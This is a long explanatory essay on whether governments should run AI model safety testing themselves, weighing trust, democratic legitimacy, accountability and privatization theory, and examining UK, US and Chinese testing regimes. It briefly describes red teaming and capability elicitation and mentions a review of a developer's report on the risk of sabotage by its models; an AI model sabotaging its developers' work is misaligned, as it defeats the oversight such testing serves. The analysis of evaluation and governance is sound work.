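# Public trust and democratic legitimacy as reasons for governments to test AI models themselves

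## Who tests AI models, and what trust and legitimacy mean

Before a company releases a powerful AI model, it usually tests whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Outsiders sometimes test it too, including firms the company hires, nonprofits, universities and, since 2023, government bodies. Some people argue that governments should do more of this testing with their own staff, because findings from a body that answers to the public have a legitimacy that findings from a company or its contractor lack. Some critics expect political pressure to skew government tests, others doubt that governments have the skill to run them, and others would rather rely on nonprofits or on private firms under public supervision.

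The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what words mean. "Trust", "legitimacy", "accountability" and "independence" each have several meanings, and the case for state testing looks stronger or weaker depending on which ones its advocates intend.

### What an evaluation can establish

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study that drew on interviews with 16 experts, found no consensus on whether the term covers only tests of the model itself or also studies of its effects on users and society. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues distinguish evaluation from verification, which means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Much of what the public wants from outside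 testing is verification, because people want somebody other than the company to check its claim that its model is safe.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name in February 2025, describes the main methods. In the method that needs the fewest resources, software puts a set of questions to the model, and another AI model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and must complete a multi-step task, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. In red teaming, human experts try to get harmful help from the model. Human uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Automated tests take a few days, while full red teaming and uplift studies can take several weeks,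 so the institute planned to keep the slower methods for models with worrying results on the quick tests.

If a tester gets a model to produce a working attack, the model has that ability. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the tester may have written poor prompts, supplied the wrong tools or never got past the safeguards. The AI Security Institute called it an open scientific question how fully testers can bring out a model's abilities, and it considered the science too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. Methods have improved since then, which reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it. Results also go out of date because even a small later change to a model can override its safety features, as the Ada Lovelace Institute points out.

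Hardly anyone outside the industry can check these results. Most outside testers get the same access as an ordinary user, according to Brundage and colleagues, and much of the evidence needed to check the results is confidential, often for good reason, since a full account of how a model's safeguards work would help people break them. Even with the documents, an insurer or a member of parliament would need an expert to interpret them. So most people who rely on an evaluation decide whether to trust the tester instead of weighing the evidence themselves.

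### Four arrangements, and four jobs

Most often, the company that builds a model (its developer) also tests it. The main examples are system cards, in which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic describe a new model's behaviour and risks. The developer knows the model best but also has the most to lose from a bad result. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a release on schedule.

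In the second arrangement, the developer chooses and pays an outside contractor to test its model. OpenAI's testing before release is the best documented case, because the company has published excerpts from its agreements. Other developers usually keep the terms secret, and some do not name their testers.

Nonprofits and universities make up the third group. The leading example is METR, a nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Nonprofits can be hard to distinguish from contractors, since some outside evaluators depend on developers for both money and access.

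The fourth arrangement is state testing, in which a government body's own staff design and run the evaluation. The main example is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute. A few cases fit none of the four arrangements. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, so each tester was independent of the developer but still part of the same industry.

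Besides running the tests, somebody has to set the standard (for instance, how much help with a weapon is too much), accredit testers (decide who is qualified), and decide whether the model goes on sale. An argument that the state should do one of these jobs does not show that it should do the others. Brundage and colleagues would have governments set minimum requirements, accredit or supervise the auditors, and punish negligent ones, while private organisations do most of the auditing.

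Most existing state testers test AI models but do not regulate them. In *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview, Knight, a former adviser at the American institute, counted ten AI safety institutes or similar offices worldwide and named only one, the EU's AI Office, as a regulator. South Korea's institute was due to take on evaluations under a new law but leave enforcement to others. A tester without power over a model's release can only inform those who have it, and for a voluntary test that usually means the developer. People interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2024 said that test results did not always change what companies did. State testers in particular risk being misunderstood, because the public may easily hear "the government tested it" as "the government approved it".

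### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, and much of the argument depends on this distinction. Trust is something people give or withhold, while trustworthiness is a quality of the person or body they are judging and consists of honesty, competence, reliability and the right motives. Pollsters can measure trust easily. O'Neill cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. Trustworthiness is far harder to measure because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, or nobody would deal with them.

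Trust and trustworthiness often don't match. Professional investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and many parents distrusted a sound measles vaccine. O'Neill concludes that raising trust is the wrong aim. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says the aim is for people to place and refuse trust intelligently. On this view, a survey showing that the public prefers government testers to company testers is not a reason to believe the government testers. It shows whom people would believe, which is a different and narrower question, though a government that wants people to act on its findings cannot ignore it.

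When people cannot judge a matter for themselves, they need indirect evidence about those who can. O'Neill treats audit as such evidence, and an outside evaluation of an AI model works the same way. She tests any such system by whether it pushes the people under scrutiny to behave better and whether it gives non-experts something they can use. Many systems pass the first test but fail the second. O'Neill observes that institutions spent twenty or thirty years tightening accountability while polls generally showed public trust falling. She does not claim that tighter accountability caused the fall everywhere, and she attributes some of it to malpractice. But a state tester that publishes long technical reports only specialists can follow is unlikely to gain much trust, however good its work.

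### Legitimacy and accountability

Legitimacy differs from trustworthiness in that it concerns the right to make a judgment rather than the quality of whoever makes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* distinguishes descriptive and normative senses of the word. Descriptive legitimacy, an idea that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, depends on what people believe about an authority. Normative legitimacy depends on whether the authority really has the right it claims, whatever people believe. In AI testing, a body has perceived legitimacy if people believe that it has the right to judge a model and that its judgment deserves acceptance. It has normative legitimacy if it actually has that right. A popular government that handed testing to a minister's friends could keep perceived legitimacy while losing normative legitimacy.

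Political scientists who study the European Union have explained where such a right could come from, and their answer applies quite well here. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens taking part and having representatives, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving problems effectively. Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to the people it affects.

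A state testing body can draw on all three sources of legitimacy. Voters elect the parliament that funds it, it can follow a fair and open procedure, and it can correctly identify dangerous models. A nonprofit can match it on procedure and may get better results, but voters had no say in creating it. Only the first source is unique to the state, so a defense of state testing based on democratic legitimacy has to show that this source matters even when another tester does the job as well or better. Schmidt thinks the three kinds of legitimacy can reinforce one another. They can also weaken one another, and even a body with a perfect mandate will soon lose legitimacy if it misses a dangerous model.

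Accountability links voters to the testers. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing a report is not enough to meet this definition, because it obliges nobody to answer questions. In a parliamentary system, officials answer to a minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to voters at elections. Bovens also describes accountability to courts, to auditors and inspectors, to professional peers, and to interest groups and the wider public. A public body usually faces several of these forums at once, each with its own standards of good conduct.

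Under this definition, it matters to whom a tester is accountable. A contractor is accountable, often strictly, but mainly to the developer that pays it. A nonprofit answers to its board and donors. Advocates of state testing value accountability to a forum that represents the people who bear the risk.

David Cash and his co-authors studied when decision makers use expert advice. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), they concluded that scientific work is more likely to have an effect when people find it credible, salient (relevant to the choice in front of them) and legitimate at the same time. The study drew on more than 30 cases, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later article on public warnings. A companion paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), defines these terms more fully. Credible information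 meets scientific standards, but most people cannot check this directly, so they judge it by who took part and which organisations stand behind it. Legitimate information comes from a process that people see as unbiased and fair to their concerns.

Strength in two of the three qualities does not make up for weakness in the third. The intended users largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it did not address their questions. In the early years of the UN's climate panel, participants from developing countries questioned its work because so few of their scientists had a part in it. Cash and colleagues also found that improving one quality can weaken another. For example, involving decision makers more closely makes the work more relevant but can make the science look political. A testing institute inside a government department faces the same trade-off. The cases came from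 water management, farming, fisheries and climate forecasting, so they are a guide to AI testing rather than evidence about it. They also concern what people perceive, and advice that people see as having all three qualities can still be wrong.

### Three kinds of independence

The AI Security Institute bases the legitimacy of outside testing largely on independence and the absence of conflicts of interest. But a tester that is independent of one party can still be beholden to another.

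The most familiar kind of independence is independence from the developer. Paying a tester the same fee whatever it finds helps, but Brundage and colleagues think this is too weak on its own, because the tester may still hope for another contract. A rule of thumb in financial auditing is that a client has become too important when it supplies a set share of a firm's annual fees, typically 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues suspect that the AI industry may need a higher limit because there are so few leading developers. Testers also depend on developers' goodwill as long as developers can choose whether to give them access, and this includes any state body with no legal right of access.

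Independence from ministers means that politicians do not choose what is tested, soften the findings or delay publication. Contractors and nonprofits have more of this independence than a government institute does. Independence from funders means that whoever pays for the work, whether a foundation, a company or a treasury, cannot influence its conclusions. For a state body, ministers and funders are largely the same people, so one dispute can threaten both its freedom and its budget. Any reduction in ministers' control also weakens voters' ability to hold the body to account, because they do so through ministers.

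### One statement from four testers

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and somebody announces that it gives no serious help with making a weapon. The claim is based on an uplift study with 80 volunteers. Forty of them attempt a harmless stand-in for one step of weapon-making with only internet search, and six succeed. The other forty attempt the same task but also have the model, and seven succeed.

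The difference is one person. With groups this small, the result is consistent with the model making no difference, but also with it raising the success rate from 15% to about a third. Whether that counts as "no serious help" is a judgment about how much risk people should accept. Whoever announces the result, listeners have to assume that the stand-in task resembles the real one, that the volunteers tried hard, and that the developer will release the same version of the model that the volunteers used. The other assumptions listeners have to make depend on who announces it.

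If the developer makes the statement, it is easy to believe that it has the necessary skill and access, but harder to believe that it is being candid. The listener has to accept that a company with a planned launch date would have announced the opposite result just as readily, and that it defined "serious" before it saw the results. The company is easier to believe if it has delayed a release over a bad result before.

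Using a contractor removes part of that worry, because its staff do not profit directly from the launch, but it adds another, because the developer picked the firm and may hire it again. To accept the statement, the listener needs to believe that the firm chose its own tests, had enough time and was free to publish bad news. The contract would show whether this was so, but it is probably confidential.

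When a university or nonprofit makes the same claim, it has no commercial motive as long as it took no money from the developer. Readers may instead doubt whether the group had a version of the model without safeguards, and whether it knew enough about weapons, a subject on which much is secret, to choose a realistic task. Donors matter too. If they are known to worry about AI, a reassuring finding is easier to believe than an alarming one, because the donors might have hoped for the alarming one. Another question is who asked the group to decide how much risk the public should bear.

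A state body has a better answer to that last question, and it may be able to draw on secret knowledge of weapons that the others lack. But because that knowledge is secret, the listener sees less of the evidence. She has to trust that the officials were competent, that the developer gave them the real model, and that ministers eager for investment in AI did not influence the wording. If she is a citizen, she can hope that a parliamentary committee will question the people responsible. If she lives in another country that will use the same model, she has no vote and no representative on that committee, so she has to judge the institute much as she would judge the nonprofit, by its methods and its record.

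## The case for testing by an accountable public body

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued for state testing at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the first international AI safety summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety, that even they did not always understand what their models could become capable of, and that they were competing to build the best models quickest. He argued that Britain should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He said that only governments could properly assess the risks to national security, and that only nation states had "the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe".

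Rishi Sunak doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, so he argued against rushing to regulate AI. He instead announced an institute inside government, now AISI, which grew out of a taskforce that had already received £100 million. In its press release of 2 November 2023, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government repeated that companies should not be relied on to mark their own homework. It promised to test models before and after release for harms ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

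Sunak combined several arguments. His remark about homework makes the point that a tester with money at stake is hard to believe. "Legitimacy" concerns who has the right to make the judgment, and "power" concerns what happens after a finding. The point about national security is a reason for states to test models, but not a democratic one, because it depends on what governments know rather than whom they answer to. A dictatorship's weapons laboratories also know things that a university does not.

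### Whom people would believe

One argument for government testing is that people have more reason to believe a report that a model is safe when it comes from a public body, which, unlike a developer or its contractor, earns nothing from a good result.

A public body earns no fees from testing, but its government may still have an economic interest in the results. In the same speech, Sunak boasted that all the leading AI companies had chosen Britain for their European headquarters, and he predicted that leading the world in safe AI would attract more jobs and investment. A government with those hopes could lose some of those jobs and investment if its own institute announced that one of these companies had built a dangerous model. The institute's staff, meanwhile, may gain from alarming findings, which help to justify their budget. These motives are less direct than a developer's interest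 in its own launch, but anyone who distrusts developers because of their incentives should consider these incentives too.

Other testers can also be free of the developer's money. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares how governments and companies divide up auditing in high-risk industries, and sorts auditors partly by what gets them rehired. An auditor chosen by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, while one chosen by a public body has a reason to do good work, because that gets it chosen again. Public bodies work under public scrutiny. Stein and colleagues warn that these types are idealized and that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also sell consulting. Still, a private firm that the government picks and pays, or a university that refuses the developer's money, could be about as free of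 that money as a government institute is.

In 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said that independence gives legitimacy to tests by governments "or other third parties" alike. It named only one additional benefit of testing by state bodies, their ability to use national security information, and described this as a benefit to governments. It did not mention Parliament or voters. AISI depends on developers for access and may prefer to present itself as a technical partner, so the omission doesn't prove that its staff reject the democratic argument, but advocates of that argument cannot cite AISI in support.

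The argument from belief gives people a reason to prefer a public body to a developer or a contractor the developer has hired, but little reason to prefer one to an independent university. Surveys are needed to find out whether people actually believe public testers more.

### Who has the right to judge

The argument from right does not depend on what people believe. It has three premises:

1. Testing a model involves value judgments about which harms to look for and how much risk is acceptable.
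2. The people exposed to the risk are owed a say in those judgments.
3. Only a public body answers to those people.

Most people who have run evaluations would agree that they involve value judgments. In 2024 AISI focused on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society such as manipulation, models that act autonomously, and the strength of safeguards. Its staff chose these areas based on where they thought the potential for harm was greatest, where government had special expertise and where others were not already working. Those criteria are sensible, but a body that cared most about discrimination in hiring would have chosen different areas. No experiment could determine which choice was right, or how much help with a weapon is too much for a model to give.

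The claim that people are owed a say rests on the kind of risk that Stein and colleagues describe, in which developers may harm third parties who never consented. Someone who has never used a chatbot, for example, could die in an epidemic that a chatbot helped to start. It is less clear how far that say should extend into technical details. People who drive over a bridge are plausibly owed a say in how safe it must be, but hardly in which equations the engineers use. Much of the dispute over state testing is about which parts of an evaluation call for public input and which are technical choices for experts.

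The weakest premise is that a public body answers to the people at risk. AISI answers, through ministers and Parliament, to British voters, who are less than 1% of the world's population. Sunak said that AI does not respect borders. Advocates can reply that answering to some of the people at risk is better than answering to none, and that governments can pool their work. When AISI opened, Britain had already agreed to collaborate with the American institute and Singapore. But such agreements extend accountability only to people whose governments take part and who have some control over those governments.

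Even British voters are connected to state testing only indirectly. No candidate has won or lost a parliamentary seat over the design of a test for biological misuse. Democratic accountability can justify state testing only if there is reason to think it still matters when the connection is this indirect.

### What the philosophers add

Philosophers who oppose private prisons, mercenary armies and outsourced welfare offices have tried to show that some tasks belong to public officials even when a private firm would do them just as well.

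Dorfman and Harel's *The Case Against Privatization* (2013) argues that a company can do exactly what the state orders without carrying out the state's decision. Its main example is punishment, which is meant to condemn a crime on behalf of the community. A company that locks somebody up for a fee has obeyed an order, but it has not expressed the community's condemnation, because it does not speak for the community. Dorfman and Harel developed the idea in a 2024 book, *Reclaiming the Public*, which Volokh reviews in detail in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (2026). The book argues that a private employee cannot simply resolve to act as the public would want, because official tasks leave too much undecided. Public officials settle those questions by working out together what the public interest requires, in a shared practice that politicians can step in and redirect.

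Dorfman and Harel's reasoning has to be extended to cover AI, and the extension works better for some parts of an evaluation than for others. A finding that forty volunteers with a model do no better than forty without it is worth the same whoever employs the researchers. Announcing that the remaining risk is acceptable is more like passing sentence, because the speaker commits everyone who will bear the risk. Their reasoning may therefore require a public official to make that judgment, even if someone else can do the measuring.

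Cordelli (2020) offers a broader theory in *The Privatized State*, starting from Kant's idea that nobody is free if another person can settle their rights and duties by private judgment. Only an institution that acts in everyone's name can legitimately settle them. On her account, contractors bring back private judgment because no contract can specify everything, and they fill the gaps in their own way. One of her examples, as Volokh recounts it, is WorkOpts, a firm that ran welfare services for American states. Its contracts required it to serve 1,200 people a year and place at least 10% of them in jobs, while its parent company required a profit of 8%. Managers met the contract terms, but caseworkers spent drastically less time with each person. Cordelli concludes that the managers were not acting in the government's name, because they read their instructions with profit in mind.

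Cordelli thinks the problem remains even when the outcome is good. In a later reply to critics, also called *The Privatized State*, Cordelli (2024) imagines lawmakers who pass exactly the law voters asked for, but only because donors have promised them favours. The donors then change their minds and give nothing. Cordelli holds that the law still carries out the donors' will. An AI tester could be in the same position if a contractor set a test's difficulty exactly where a conscientious official would have, but did so because it expected no complaint from its client. The result would be identical, but on Cordelli's view the public would still have been subject to a private judgment. Readers who care only about whether the result is accurate will see nothing wrong here, and more evidence is unlikely to change their minds.

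Her argument applies to decisions that change people's rights and duties. Voluntary evaluations do not change these, so her argument gives only weak support for most of today's state testers, which cannot stop a release. It would give much stronger support for a body whose findings could keep a model off the market.

### What the critics reply

Volokh, a law professor who judges institutions by their results, rejects all of these arguments. His simplest reply is that the state can write its demands into the contract. If people worry that private testers work in secret or ignore the public interest, the government can require them to publish their methods, appear before parliamentary committees, accept instructions from officials and agree that they can be dismissed without compensation. Firms that dislike the terms need not bid. Dorfman and Harel concede that a private firm's employees could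 count as public officials if they deferred to the state in everything to do with the task, although they call the possibility "fantastic". Volokh takes this concession to mean that the objection is to badly designed contracts, not to private firms as such.

Volokh also criticizes how Dorfman and Harel treat independent agencies. They say that officials must be open to political direction, yet they accept election commissions and other bodies that lawmakers have shielded from it. They explain that an independent official holds only a mandate, which the public can withdraw, while a contractor has rights against the state. Volokh answers that a government can let a contract lapse, or break it and pay damages, but has to change the law to redirect an independent agency, which by that measure is harder to control than a contractor.

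This criticism matters a great deal for AI testing, because many people who want governments to test models also want to shield the testers from ministers, and that shielding also weakens voters' control. They can still say that Parliament created the body, set its duties and could abolish it, but Parliament can do the same with a private tester that works under a statute.

Another objection is that the philosophers compare actual contractors with ideal governments. Cordelli's conditions for legitimate democratic rule include voters who listen to reasons and no group that is permanently outvoted. Volokh, writing early in Donald Trump's second term, does not think the United States meets them. If neither governments nor contractors meet the standard, the theory does not show which falls further short. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of Cordelli's book,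 argues that policymaking by bureaucrats has much the same legitimacy problem that she finds in privatization. Cordelli partly agrees. She would put members of the public, chosen by lot, on the boards of public agencies, with the power to veto regulations, so an institute run entirely by civil servants would not meet her standard either.

The philosopher Joseph Heath takes a middle position in *Debating privatization*. He thinks arguments of this kind are valid for a very small number of "core" state operations but little help in other cases. Deciding how much catastrophic risk a population must live with is plausibly a core operation, but running benchmark questions through a model is not.

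Public provision can also be defended on less metaphysical grounds. The legal philosopher John Gardner, quoted at length on Jotwell, a site where scholars review legal writing, thought it too narrow to ask who performs a single task better. In his view, people who judge by results can also count the effects on the political system, including a steady transfer of power from democratic oversight to large corporations. Dorfman and Harel (2015) take up this point in *Against Privatization as Such*, arguing that privatization weakens shared responsibility and political engagement, a loss that comparing services one at a time will not reveal. For AI, this would mean that a country could hire excellent private testers and still end up with officials, politicians and voters who understand less about the technology and feel less responsible for it. This is a prediction that evidence could support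 or refute.

### Whether findings lead to action

The argument from consequences is that people more readily accept findings from a public body, and that accepted findings are easier to act on. A minister who wants to delay a model's release needs the developer, the courts and the public to accept the decision. If they all dispute the test, the minister may give up or act too late.

AISI began with plenty of goodwill. The UK government's announcement of its launch included supportive statements from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from American, Canadian, Japanese and Singaporean officials. But the institute had not yet published a finding against anyone. A company risks little by supporting an institute at that stage, and its support doesn't show that it would accept a result that kept it from launching a model.

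Whether people accept a test result also depends on the test itself. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a problem raised by the researcher Luca Righetti. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably no use to a would-be attacker, but one that can may still be no use, because answering questions is not the same as helping a novice make a weapon. Policymakers therefore cannot tell from a high score whether a model is dangerous. Righetti suggests that testers start from the evidence that would convince policymakers and the public to pause development, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon, and work backwards to a practical test. A convincing trial by a university might well do more to persuade a government to act than an ambiguous benchmark from its own institute.

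Who bears the burden of proof also matters. Righetti assumes that governments must show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues also review, would require developers to show that it is safe. Under that rule, a government could refuse permission without running any tests, and its main task would be to judge evidence that others supply.

Finally, public acceptance of findings is only good if the findings are right. When an official test wrongly clears a model, public trust in the test makes the mistake worse, because insurers, customers and other governments stop looking for problems. The argument from consequences therefore relies on the argument from belief and on the competence of the testers. Sunak's "power" lets a state turn a finding into an order, which a nonprofit cannot do. But a state can do this with anyone's finding, as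 long as its officials can judge it.

### Nine auditing regimes

Governments have often had to choose between inspecting an industry themselves and leaving the work to others. Stein and colleagues looked at nine cases, eight American and one European. The cases cover aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, the risks of financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. They divide an audit into three steps: developing the methods and rules, collecting the evidence, and judging it.

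Public bodies tended to do more of this work where the product could seriously harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, a company's claims were costly to check, and the information involved was sensitive. The paper calls this combination "criticality". Public involvement was also greater in industries with a few dominant firms, perhaps because an agency with a fixed staff can inspect a handful of companies but not thousands of products. American public bodies take a large part in all three steps for aircraft. For cybersecurity at nuclear plants, they judge the evidence and share the work of collecting it with the operators. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors.

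The measurements behind this pattern are rough. To estimate how uncertain a risk was, for example, the authors counted the pages of technical standards and how many standards were still drafts. They rated each industry from 1 to 3 on several such factors and averaged the ratings. Nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66, power-grid cybersecurity 1.86 and accounting 1.43. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, because the authors could not determine how severe its risks are or how concentrated the industry will remain. AI might therefore need less public involvement than power-grid cybersecurity or more than nuclear cybersecurity.

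Stein and colleagues state that they describe what these regimes do and did not measure how well they work. They assume that a regime works well when the type of auditor suits the type of risk. They also note that politics and historical accident shaped who does what. The pattern shows that direct public testing is a normal response to dangerous and poorly understood technology, but it does not show that aircraft are safer than they would be if private firms did more of the work.

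For AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks, expose sensitive information and require more access to the model than ordinary users get. It recommends leaving audits of company governance, most security audits and simple benchmarks to private auditors under public oversight. Even for the most critical tests, though, it considers outside specialists suitable as long as a public body appoints them, so the state would control the testing without carrying it out itself.

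### Running the tests or only ordering them

Someone can accept every premise of the argument from right and still deny that officials should run tests. On this view, the public is owed a say in which harms matter and how much risk is too much, so the state should choose the harms, set the thresholds and judge the evidence. Collecting the evidence is a technical job, which the state can commission from whoever does it best. Dorfman and Harel's theory seems to allow this, and Stein and colleagues' division of an audit into steps shows where the state would hand over the work.

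Defenders of state testing reply that the technical work involves many choices that affect the verdict. AISI's description of its methods supports this. Its staff must decide how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities, whether to break its safeguards, what extra training and software tools to give it, and how to mark open-ended answers. When they compare people with and without the model, they must also decide how skilled the volunteers should be, how much time to give them and whether to reward success.

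When a government sets a safety threshold but leaves the design of the test to a firm it hires, the firm's choices can decide whether a model passes. Suppose the rule is that no model may raise a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by more than ten percentage points. One firm might give its volunteers an afternoon and test the ordinary public version of the model. If 15% succeed with only internet search and 20% succeed when they also have the model, the model passes. Another firm might give its volunteers a week and a cash prize for success, and test a version without safeguards. If 20% succeed without the model and 45% succeed with it, the model fails, even though both firms followed their instructions.

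Some of these choices are purely technical. If one prompt gets more out of a model than another, it is the better prompt for finding out what the model can do, whatever the tester's politics. Value judgments arise when time or money runs out and someone has to decide which mistake to risk. A quick test is more likely to miss a danger, and a very demanding one is more likely to hold back a useful product needlessly. These decisions are common because evaluations before a release nearly always run short of time.

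A supporter of private testing can answer, as Volokh would, that the government should put the week, the prize and the unprotected model into the contract. That would largely work in a settled field. But in AI, officials can write such a contract only if they know which choices matter this year, and some choices arise halfway through a test, when a model does something nobody expected. Cordelli warns in her reply to critics that governments lose this knowledge as they outsource. She says they become less able to gather basic information about performance, pick competent contractors and enforce contracts, while higher salaries draw their experts into private firms. Stein and colleagues advise AI safety institutes to build expertise by carrying out audits themselves.

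This is a good argument for some state testing, but it no longer rests on a claim of right. The argument is that officials need practice to judge other people's work, and they can get that without running every test. The point about discretion also favours officials less clearly than it first seems to. A civil servant who picks a prompt or decides when to end a test is also making a choice that no voter will hear about. Cordelli relies on the ethos of public office to guide such choices. But Sunak took pride in having recruited leading figures in AI, and such recruits may bring their habits of judgment with them from companies and universities. Officials' choices are more public than a contractor's only if somebody with authority can find out about them and ask for reasons, and a government could demand records of such choices from a private tester too.

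The argument from right therefore supports public control over thresholds, over the final judgment, and over the choices in test design that determine which mistakes to risk. To exercise it, a government needs staff who have recently run difficult tests, including some on the most dangerous abilities. How many tests they need to run will probably change. In aviation, medical products and several other industries that Stein and colleagues studied, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote more standardized guidelines, and gradually handed work to private auditors. If AI follows the same course, officials will most need to run tests while the methods are still unsettled.

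## The case that government testing becomes political

A government that tests AI models may also buy them, and it wants the companies that build them to create jobs and beat foreign rivals. It also cares how the models' answers portray it. Critics of state testing argue that a testing body inside such a government will eventually reach the findings its superiors want. They add that official status makes this worse, because people discount a company's praise of its own model but may believe a slanted government report.

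Government testing can become political even if the scientists are honest and every number they report is correct, because someone with an interest in the outcome can decide what to measure, which models to compare and when to publish.

The American testing centre is responsible for both testing models and advancing some of these interests. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses the centre's new name, it leads evaluations of risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It is also industry's main contact in government, assesses the AI systems of "adversaries", guards against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and helps to secure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. The centre can still measure a Chinese model honestly, but these duties give it a preferred result, so a reader in Jakarta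 has good reason to check its work.

### Where politics can enter a test

The easiest way to slant testing is to choose the targets. A government that checks only foreign models for propaganda will miss any in domestic ones. It can also choose criteria that concern trade more than safety, such as by scoring models on price and popularity in a security report. A press office can then choose how to describe the results, since a model that is "eight months behind" is also as good as the world's best model of eight months ago. Officials can publish a report just before a vote or delay it until it is no longer useful. They can also make a firm's contract or permission to launch a product depend on the result.

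Published methods and replication are the usual defences, and they work much better against false scores than against missing tests or misleading press releases. Anyone with the test questions and access to the model can catch a false score. But nobody can rerun a test that the government never ordered, and replicating a result does not correct a press release that misrepresents it.

### China's test of political content

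China openly tests models for their politics. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) treat this requirement as an extension of China's online censorship, in which companies remove forbidden content and the state checks that they do.

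Much of the current standard, in force since November 2025, resembles a Western safety benchmark. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, lists 31 risks. Many would be uncontroversial anywhere, such as sex discrimination, invasion of privacy and inaccurate medical information. But the first group covers violations of "socialist core values", and it lists terrorism and pornography alongside inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and "harming the national image".

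For the assessment, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the political and discrimination groups and 20 for each of the others. The test uses a random sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. Two further samples, of at least 300 questions each, measure refusals. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics and must instead keep the model's answers within permitted limits.

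The drafters included a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, as well as Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, which are among the companies being tested. CSET's translators question how far officials can enforce the stricter rules in such a competitive industry.

The standard is public, but the official test is much more obscure. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes how the test worked then. Companies submitted their own test results and gave provincial CAC offices accounts to try the model before release. Some lawyers said that the CAC had handed this testing to outside agencies, which Bit Wise could not identify. Companies that fell short adjusted their models and tried again, and the authorities published only the successes. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the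 PRC, part 2* reproduces a *Financial Times* interview with an employee whose company failed its first audit. The employee said the reason "wasn't very clear", so the company asked its peers, guessed what to change, and passed months later.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan refused 60% of the time and DeepSeek about 36%, while no American model refused more than 2.8%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that weaker technology wasn't the main cause. A version of ChatGLM that predated the rules refused only 10% of the time. Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves that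 regulation caused the refusals, and the comparison over time is weak because it includes only one early model.

Supporters of state testing can fairly reply that their argument depends on democratic accountability, which China lacks. No opposition party can question the CAC in parliament, and voters cannot remove the people who direct it. The Chinese case is therefore weak evidence about testing by a body that does answer to the public. It does show that published criteria and exact pass marks do not protect testing from politics. Publication lets outsiders see that "harming the national image" counts as a safety risk, but it gives nobody in China the power to remove that risk from the list.

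### The order against "woke AI"

The United States, which has competitive elections and independent courts, has also turned a contested value into an official criterion for AI. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. He gave diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of ideology, calling it one of the "most pervasive and destructive". He counted the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI.

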